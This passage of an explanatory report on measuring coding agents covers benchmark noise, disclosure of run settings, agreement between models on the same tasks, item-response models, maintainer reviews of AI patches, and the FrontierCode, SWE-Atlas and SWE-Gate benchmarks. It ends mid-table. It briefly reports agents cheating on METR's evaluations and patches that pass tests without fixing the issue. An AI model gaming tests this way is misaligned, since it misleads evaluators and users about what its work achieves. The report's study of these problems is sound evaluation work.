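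A limit can be reasonable. A company that will spend at most $2 on each bug needs to know what an agent can do for $2. An evaluator testing whether a model has a dangerous capability should set a higher limit, because someone who wanted to misuse the model might also spend more.

The computers running the tests add more variation. A program can stop halfway through if its container has too little memory, and a good solution can exceed the time limit on a slow machine. The company AI21, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, analyzed more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs and found that the resources given to each container, the way the runs were organized and the random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) materially affected the pass rate, even with the same model and harness. Anthropic has reported similar noise in its own evaluations.

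Repeating the runs doesn't average out a fault that affects all of them, such as a memory limit that is always too low. Evaluators also have to decide whether to repeat runs that crash because of infrastructure problems or count them as failures. If 3% of runs crash, counting them as failures could lower the score by up to three points. METR often has to restart runs, and its staff review suspected cheating before they finalize a score. But in June 2026 METR said that cheating had prevented it from producing a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert.

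### What to publish with a score

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require that submissions report the model, the harness version, the dataset version and an exact identifier for the software environment. They also propose that each submission include at least one test that changes something other than the model, such as the harness. Readers need a few more details to estimate the error from other sources.

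| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, and number of tasks in each repository or family | Readers can estimate the effective number of tasks |
| Exact model and its reasoning setting | One model name can cover several levels of effort |
| Harness version, and a result with a standard harness | Readers can see how much the harness contributes |
| Limits on tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached them | A low limit can hide what the agent is able to do |
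| Processor, memory and internet access | Weak machines cause failures, and internet access may expose answers |
| Runs per task, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt | The best of several attempts is higher than the average |
| Method for calculating the error margin | A margin based only on repeated runs ignores the choice of tasks |
| Number of crashed, repeated and re-scored runs | These decisions can change the score |

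Evaluators should also publish the result of every run on every task. For private benchmarks, they can replace the task names with codes and still show which tasks belong to the same family. Outsiders can then calculate their own error margins and compare two agents task by task. METR publishes its data and analysis code, which let Nguyen and Fithian, and later ErnestScribbler, recalculate its horizons under different assumptions.

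## What it means that models succeed and fail on the same tasks

When one model fails a task, other models usually fail it too. This makes comparisons between models on the same tasks more precise than their separate error margins suggest, but it also means that if the chosen tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard, every model's score will be too high or too low.

### Agreement task by task

A benchmark's results form a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and the model's success rate on that task in each cell. The RE-Bench page from Stanford AIMS Lab, for example, shows such a table for 37 models and seven tasks. The inter-model correlation is the correlation between two rows. It is 1 if the two models' success rates rise and fall in exact proportion from task to task, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if each model tends to do better on tasks where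 the other does worse.

Suppose two models each attempt 200 tasks once. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model B passes | Model B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 121 | 19 | 140 |
| Model A fails | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

For results that are either a pass or a failure, the correlation is

(121 × 51 − 19 × 9) / √(140 × 60 × 130 × 70) ≈ 0.69

If the models' results were unrelated, both would pass only about 91 of the same tasks (70% × 65% × 200).

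Kwa and colleagues correlated the task success rates of each pair of models in METR's 2025 study, averaging over about eight runs per task. They give the average correlation as about 0.73 in the main text and 0.71 in an appendix. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of luck, so the correlation between single attempts would be lower.

Leading coding agents overlap just as much in which tasks they solve and fail. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't include the higher scores that companies have announced themselves. The two best agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They had 378 successes and 86 failures in common, which gives a correlation of 0.78. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Among the 16 strongest agents, the stronger of a pair typically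 solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If successes fell on tasks at random, the figure would be about 77%.

A single ordering of the tasks by difficulty therefore predicts most results. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this on agents whose results had not contributed to the ordering. In 92% of pairs consisting of a task that such an agent solved and one that it failed, more of the other agents had solved the first task than the second.

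So much overlap limits what a team can gain by using several agents. The two leading agents together solved 414 tasks, only 18 more than either did alone, and the top ten together solved 449. Some of the extra successes are probably luck, because a second run of the same agent would also solve a few new tasks. The team would also need to identify the correct patch when the agents disagree.

### What remains after removing task length

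Much of the agreement comes from some tasks simply being longer than others. Imagine a suite with 100 one-minute tasks and 100 eight-hour tasks. Two models each pass 95% of the short tasks and 5% of the long ones, and chance alone determines which. Each model passes half of the suite, and both pass the same task 45.25% of the time, so their correlation is

(0.4525 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.81

The models have nothing in common except that both find long tasks harder, yet their correlation is higher than METR's average.

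To remove this effect, Kwa and colleagues calculated excess success rates:

excess success rate = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

The predicted rate comes from the model's time horizon and the task's length. A model with a one-hour horizon has a predicted rate of 50% on a one-hour task. If it passes six runs out of eight, its excess success rate is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5, which means it succeeded 50% more often than predicted. A weaker model with a predicted rate of 25% that passes three runs out of eight also has an excess of 0.5, so the task was easier for both models than its length would suggest.

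The average correlation between models' excess success rates was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the raw rates, so task length explains much of the agreement between models but not all of it. The 0.38 is only a rough measure of the agreement that length doesn't explain. With eight runs per task, luck affects each rate, which tends to lower the correlation. Dividing by the predicted rate also gives great weight to surprising successes on long tasks. The excess can reach 19 on a task with a predicted rate of 5%, but only about 0.05 on one with a predicted rate of 95%.

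The remaining agreement could come partly from tasks that are difficult in ways human time doesn't capture. Kwa and colleagues mention two tasks, among the hardest for their length, in which the agent has to identify a hidden function while each test of it uses up a limited resource. Errors in the human times would also create agreement. If METR recorded ten minutes for a task that takes an hour, every model would seem to do badly on it.

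AI developers train on much of the same public code, so their models probably handle the same popular tools well and the same obscure ones badly. METR also ran most of the study's models in the same harness, which had only a simple method for keeping long sessions within a model's memory limit. Any task that this method handled poorly would have been harder for all the models run in that harness.

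Flawed tasks also cause shared failures, for example when a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention. One HCAST task asked about "the AR report", but the report was named "ARA". OpenAI's o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. In a variant of the task, METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the misleading phrase from the question. People took more than twice as long, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

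The correlation alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, but the time estimates that reviewers made for SWE-bench Verified can help. Liu and colleagues compared these estimates with the leaderboard results. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten agents solved, the reviewers had expected 49% to take less than 15 minutes and none to take more than four hours. Of the 51 that none solved, they had expected 14% to take less than 15 minutes and 33% to take more than an hour. Real difficulty therefore seems to explain a good part of the agreement. But the 14% is about seven supposedly quick tasks, which are good places to look for faulty tests.

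Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination and found no clear relationship between an issue's age and the top agents' success. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence against contamination. Nearly all the tasks are old enough for recent models to have seen them in training, so comparing older issues with newer ones may reveal little.

### Shared errors make comparisons more precise

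When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and much of the error disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If SE(A) and SE(B) are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the models' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

In the 200-task example, model A's score of 70% has a standard error of 3.24 points, and model B's score of 65% has a standard error of 3.37 points. If their results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(3.24² + 3.37²), or 4.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for A's five-point lead would run from −4 to 14 points. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 2.6 points and the interval runs from 0 to 10. The evaluator would need more than three times as many tasks to get the same precision from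 independent results.

Readers who see only the two percentages can't make this correction, because they don't know how often the models succeeded on the same tasks. This is another reason to publish task-by-task results.

The extra precision may still not be enough to separate models with very similar scores. Liu and colleagues compared each of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with the next one down, using a paired test based only on the tasks where the two agents' results differ. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. In the median pair, the agents disagreed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by just one. With 61 disagreements, the totals would have to differ by about 15 tasks (1.96 × √61), or three percentage points, to be significantly different. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and agent scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed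 significantly on the same test.

### Absolute levels stay uncertain

Correlation is a disadvantage when the question is how capable models are, not which one is better. Suppose an evaluator tests K models on the same tasks to estimate how well current models do on some kind of work. If each score has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of the K scores has an error variance of

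σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging scores over more models reduces the error specific to each model, but not the error they share, which has variance ρσ². At ρ = 0.7, the average of ten models' scores has 73% of the variance of a single score, and adding more models can't bring it below 70%. If each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.0 if the errors were independent. Only more tasks, or more varied ones, can reduce the shared error.

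METR's time horizons have the same weakness. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks models find easy will lengthen every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any particular model. Suppose two models released a year apart have true horizons of 10 and 40 minutes. If the suite is too easy and doubles both estimates, to 20 and 80 minutes, the second horizon is still four times the first, and the doubling time is still six months.

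Forecasts also depend far more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which would give a one-month horizon in about 4.8 years. That date would come 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

The errors cancel only if they affect old and new models by the same factor. A model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability, which are a few minutes long for GPT-4 and several hours long for Claude Opus 4.5. A poor choice of long tasks can therefore distort the newer model's horizon while leaving the older one's almost unchanged. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so the measured increase between GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.5 grew from about five doublings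 to six and a half.

The method of analysis can cause a similar distortion. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake in the curve fitting shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, so it has little effect on a trend fitted over six years but can noticeably change one fitted to a single year.

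### Correlation between benchmarks

Researchers can make the same comparison with whole benchmarks in place of the tasks in the table, checking how similarly they rank the models. Epoch AI did this for 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

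Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and it connects the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. A model gets a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates the index to the expected score. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark will saturate quickly. A benchmark with a shallower curve can distinguish between models over a wider range of capability.

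The index can be used to compare models released too far apart to have useful scores on the same test. Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, partly because it is calculated from their scores. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index represents some benchmarks much less well than others. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

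### One general ability or several

The strongest evidence for a single general ability comes from a principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one such sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them. Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

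A sample that covers several years can produce high correlations even if the benchmarks disagree about every model of the same generation. Take four old models and four new ones. Both benchmarks place all the new models above all the old ones, but within each generation their rankings are unrelated. For example, the models that benchmark A ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 have ranks 2, 4, 1 and 3 on benchmark B, and the old models follow the same pattern from 5 to 8. The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the rank correlation is

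1 − (6 × 20) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.76

This is higher than Epoch AI's median, but neither benchmark would help predict the other's ranking of current models. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own data, which for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart in ability will come in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

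The same thing happens within SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues calculated its reliability, which is roughly the correlation to expect between agents' scores on these tasks and their scores on a similar set of the same size. It was 0.994 for all 134 agents on the leaderboard and 0.475 for the top ten. The benchmark reliably distinguishes 2023 agents from 2025 agents, but its scores are a poor guide to the order of the top agents, which is what most readers want to know.

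Epoch AI also found signs of a second dimension, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it do better than their general level predicts on tasks that involve acting on a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The dimension was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

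A general dimension could have two causes. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many skills and happen to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But under the contingent explanation, a skill that developers haven't worked on might not improve at all, so a high index score would be poor evidence that a model can do unusual kinds of work.

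Experiments that change a model's training can help distinguish the two. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested whether benchmarks disagree because some models have had more practice for a particular test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they gave 61 models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.51 to 0.74, so the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 75% to 87%, ignoring ties. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 69% to 85%.

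This supports the idea that models have a general ability, partly hidden by differences in their preparation. In this study, that ability was closely related to how much computation went into a model's original training. However, the models were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but they ranged from a tiny version of GPT-2 to much more capable systems. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and included no agentic coding.

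In an experiment closer to coding work, JetBrains researchers trained models separately on writing, completing or repairing functions from Django. Each model improved on the task it was trained on, but the gains transferred poorly to the other two, and some scores fell. This is compatible with the train-before-test result. Training on one kind of task can raise a model's score on it without improving general ability, and giving every model the same task-specific training makes the general differences easier to see. Companies don't give their models the same task-specific training, which makes leaderboards harder to interpret.

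Even perfect agreement between benchmarks wouldn't show that they predict useful work. Most coding benchmarks have complete instructions and automatic grading. If real projects require a skill that none of these benchmarks test, the benchmarks can agree with one another and still rank models wrongly for those projects.

### Item-response models of coding agents

Item response theory applies the idea of a general ability to individual tasks. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

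p = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. METR measures difficulty in human time, but this method estimates it from the agents' results, so an agent's estimated ability can change when other agents join the table. The two approaches seem to be compatible: Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, cite research showing that estimated difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

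A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination, which describes how sharply the task separates weaker agents from stronger ones. Two agents that solve the same number of tasks can then have different estimated abilities if one solves more of the highly discriminating tasks. The extension made little difference for SWE-bench Verified, where Bulut found a correlation of 0.995 between ability estimates with and without discrimination.

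Both studies split an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the harness. Ge and colleagues added the two parts together, while Bulut included a third part for how well a particular model and harness work together. The table shows how much of the variation in ability Bulut attributed to each part.

| Data | Model | Harness | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
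| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and harnesses | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. In the second row, every model ran in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. That row covers only ten models and ten harnesses, so the 95% interval for the model's share is wide, from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench has much more overlap, and the result there is similar.

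Liu and colleagues emphasize the harness more, having found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 30 percentage points across nine harnesses. Both findings can be true, because 30 points is the gap between the best and worst harness, while Bulut's percentages describe the typical spread. The model's share also depends on which models are in the data. When they range from the weak systems of 2023 to the leaders of 2026, differences between models are bound to dominate. The harness probably accounts for a larger share among the current leaders, whose abilities are much closer.

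Adding the model's and the harness's contributions approximates their combined score well. Bulut predicted scores for new combinations using only runs of each model with other harnesses and each harness with other models. The predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Some combinations are exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in the overlapping SWE-bench data, 53%, with EPAM's harness, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that harness, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

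### Finding redundant tasks and adding informative ones

A designer can take the models a benchmark is meant to compare and count the tasks that some pass and others fail. Tasks that all the models pass or all fail don't affect the comparison. Across all 134 agents in Liu and colleagues' study, 94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had mixed results. That share fell to 33% for the top ten agents and 7% for the top two.

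Discrimination scores can be misleading when the goal is to compare the leading agents. Tasks that the top ten all passed or all failed had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than tasks that separated them (1.82). Those in the first group were very good at distinguishing agents from different years. Benchmark designers should therefore judge tasks by how current leading models perform on them.

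A designer can find another kind of redundancy by comparing the table's columns instead of its rows. If two tasks have similar results across models even after allowing for difficulty, as crosswords of different sizes might, the second adds little information. Removing it saves money and keeps one skill from counting twice.

Removing the tasks that top agents all solve or all fail doesn't make comparisons between agents more precise. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on only the 209 tasks that gave mixed results among the top 20. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but the paired test still found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighboring agents, because it already ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail.

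Adding more tasks of the same kind is inefficient too. For a typical pair of leading agents with 54 disagreements and totals that differ by two, Liu and colleagues estimate that a significant result would take about 26,000 tasks. About 900 would be enough if the agents disagreed just as often but one won 60% of the disagreements. The designer should therefore look for new kinds of work on which models differ consistently, such as another programming language or a longer project, and try out a few tasks of each kind. Choosing individual tasks because a favored model passes them would bias the comparison toward that model. It is safer to choose kinds of work based on the benchmark's stated purpose and include a representative sample of each.

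Difficulty estimates can also reduce the number of tasks each new agent has to attempt. A task is most informative when the agent has about a 50% chance of passing it, so an adaptive test chooses each task to match the agent's current estimated ability. In Bulut's study, 25 tasks chosen this way predicted an agent's score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average, while the plain pass rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points. This could save a lot of money, since Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a full run at $350 to $500. But an error of 3.2 points is still too large to rank the leading agents, and the method needs reliable difficulty estimates. Bulut cites a warning that 30 models are too few to provide them, which rules out the method for most new benchmarks.

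Ge and colleagues can estimate a task's difficulty before any agent has attempted it, using its description, code, tests and reference solution. They measured accuracy as the chance that their method gives a random success a higher predicted probability of success than a random failure, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored 84% on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72% for a prediction based only on each agent's average score. It scored at most 70% on SWE-bench Pro when it had no results from that benchmark to learn from. These predictions are accurate enough to help a designer decide which candidate tasks to try first, but not to replace the trial runs.

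## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

Maintainers have to maintain a change after they merge it, so they may refuse code that works but is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or duplicates something the project already has. Ordinary tests rarely detect these problems. Researchers have studied the difference between passing tests and being acceptable to maintainers by having maintainers review patches that had already passed, and by building benchmarks that grade acceptability directly.

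### METR's study with four maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 95 come from these three projects. METR recruited the maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

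The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. METR used the failed patches only to check for tests that were too strict. In the main results, it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

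Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when someone reported the issue. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. It also removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

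The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They saw different patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that seeing an issue more than once made them stricter or more lenient.

### Measuring the gap against human patches

Maintainers don't always agree, so some refusals say more about the reviewer than about the code. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as the highest rate that an agent could reasonably reach:

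adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had a patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing AI patches even after the adjustment.

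METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, its standard error is about seven points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The average adjusted rate would then be between 28% and 41%, still far below 58%.

About two thirds of the unadjusted gap came from patches that needed more than small finishing touches. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. This reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 23.8.

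### Why maintainers refused working patches

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. In the most serious cases, the patch didn't resolve the issue or contained a bug that the tests had missed. Other patches broke unrelated code. The mildest category was poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards. The gap therefore comes partly from weak tests and partly from requirements that the tests were never meant to check.

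The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet also had more patches that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 had more patches that passed the tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them because they rejected most of the additional ones for code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

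GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, which lowered its ranking. It passed the tests on 61 tasks, and Opus 4 passed on 60. When METR converted the results to time horizons, GPT-5 led Opus 4 by 39 minutes to 35 based on the tests, but trailed it by two minutes to four based on the maintainers' decisions. Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to eight. SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for these horizons to be precise, but drops this large are hard to attribute to noise.

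### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 20 points, so the gap between them may not have grown. The table shows how the result varied between projects. A positive number in the last column means the gap was growing.

| Project | Average gap (points) | Yearly change in the gap (points) | Standard error of the yearly change |
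|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |

The gap exists in all three projects, but it seems to have been shrinking in scikit-learn. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were the best available when released, the yearly change fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak.

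### What the study leaves open

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get review comments and revise their code. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more revision. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

The comparison with human patches is also uneven. Those patches were final versions that included any changes the original reviewers requested. People's first drafts would probably have scored below 68%, and a lower human baseline would raise the models' adjusted rates. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, because those patches were already part of the software.

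Projects normally run automatic checks on each pull request for problems such as formatting mistakes and failing tests. METR couldn't run these on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Without the checks, the maintainers could have been more cautious or missed some mistakes.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified has since risen to 97%, so it can barely rise further. If later models write better code, the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance on this benchmark must eventually narrow. The study also covers only one harness and three mature Python projects.

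### METR's earlier study of larger changes

METR had made a similar comparison on harder tasks in its *Research Update* (August 2025). It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 issues and judged none ready to merge.

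That result sounds worse than it is, because 11 of the 15 patches had also failed the tests. Only the other four test whether passing code is acceptable. None of them was, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 60%, so the types of problem are more informative than the rate.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
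|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests made little difference. One passing patch was for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji that consist of several characters. It passed all 26 tests, which METR considered very thorough. But the agent had written its own code to count the characters, although the project already had a function for this. It had also added unnecessary checks and supplied inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix the patch in 15 minutes.

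The estimated time to make the four passing patches mergeable averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had spent on the average issue. An unmergeable patch can therefore still be a useful start, although METR describes these estimates as rough and subjective.

The percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly. The human patches in the August study changed over 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the March study, and larger changes leave more room for mistakes. METR's staff did the August reviews themselves, without human patches mixed in as a check. They also counted missing tests against the agent, which the March maintainers ignored. Ignoring missing tests wouldn't have changed the August result, because every patch had at least three of the five problems.

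### FrontierCode

Hiring maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, Cognition instead had maintainers write down their standards once so a program can apply them repeatedly. According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, as a human contributor would.

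The rubric for a task can combine several kinds of check.

| What the check covers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Hidden tests run on the agent's code |
| Behavior in open-ended tasks | A language model first adapts the tests or the code, for example to match the names the agent chose |
| Building, formatting and existing features | Commands must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
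| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the agent may change, sometimes with a language model checking where the changes are |
| Code quality | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

The check on the agent's own tests catches a common kind of empty test that would have passed even before the fix. Adapting hidden tests to the agent's code addresses the problem in the Pylint task, where an agent could fail for naming a helper function differently. However, a model that rewrites a test may accidentally weaken it.

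The blockers, which a patch must clear to score anything, aren't limited to correctness. A patch can also fail for being slow or for changing files it had no reason to touch. For the benchmark as a whole,

score = share of patches that clear every blocker × average rubric score of those patches

The share of patches that maintainers would accept can therefore be higher than the score, but it can't be lower, because no patch can earn more than 100% of the available points. If the patches that clear every blocker earn 80% of those points on average, a score of 49% means that about 61% of patches are acceptable.

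Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced a harder version of the benchmark, with 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The table compares eight models' scores on the two versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
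| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The new version separates the models much better: the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best in the company's comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month.

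Part of the added difficulty comes from criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent has to fix both. These criteria resemble the "wide" tests that OpenAI counted as faults in SWE-bench Verified, since both check for something the instructions leave out. They differ in whether a careful programmer could work out the missing requirement from the code. An agent can find a second copy of a bug by searching the code, but it could not have found the two unrelated issues in the SymPy task that way. Many cases will fall in between, and FrontierCode relies on its task authors and reviewers to judge them.

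Cognition also sells coding agents and trains its own models, so it competes on its own benchmark. The results for its model SWE-2 don't suggest favoritism, since it dropped from third to sixth among the eight models. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the benefit of that training carried over.

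Outsiders can't check the grading, however, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. The models also run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### SWE-Atlas and SWE-Gate

SWE-Atlas uses rubrics to grade work that tests can't grade well. Tests can check whether a refactoring broke anything, for example, but not whether it improved the code. Three experts reviewed each task. According to Berndt and colleagues, an answer succeeds only if it meets every mandatory criterion in the rubric and passes any automatic checks. For refactoring and test writing, the benchmark also reports a pass rate for the rubric alone, which helps readers distinguish poor quality from broken code. Results differ between task categories, so a single overall score hides some of what the benchmark measures.

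*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns code reviewers' requests into tests. The researchers collected review comments from mature Python projects, kept the requests that a program could check, and had an AI agent build similar situations in other projects. The agent inserted a bug and wrote two sets of tests, one for the repair and one for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, a data-analysis library should raise an error when a user tries to save an unsupported type of data, and the reviewer requires the error message to name the type. A patch that raises an error without naming the type passes the repair tests but fails the reviewer's.

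The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 projects. The researchers ran four models on them twice, once with the requirement stated in the instructions and once without it.

| Model | Repair works, requirement stated | Both pass, requirement stated | Repair works, not stated | Both pass, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 75.6% | 41.3% |
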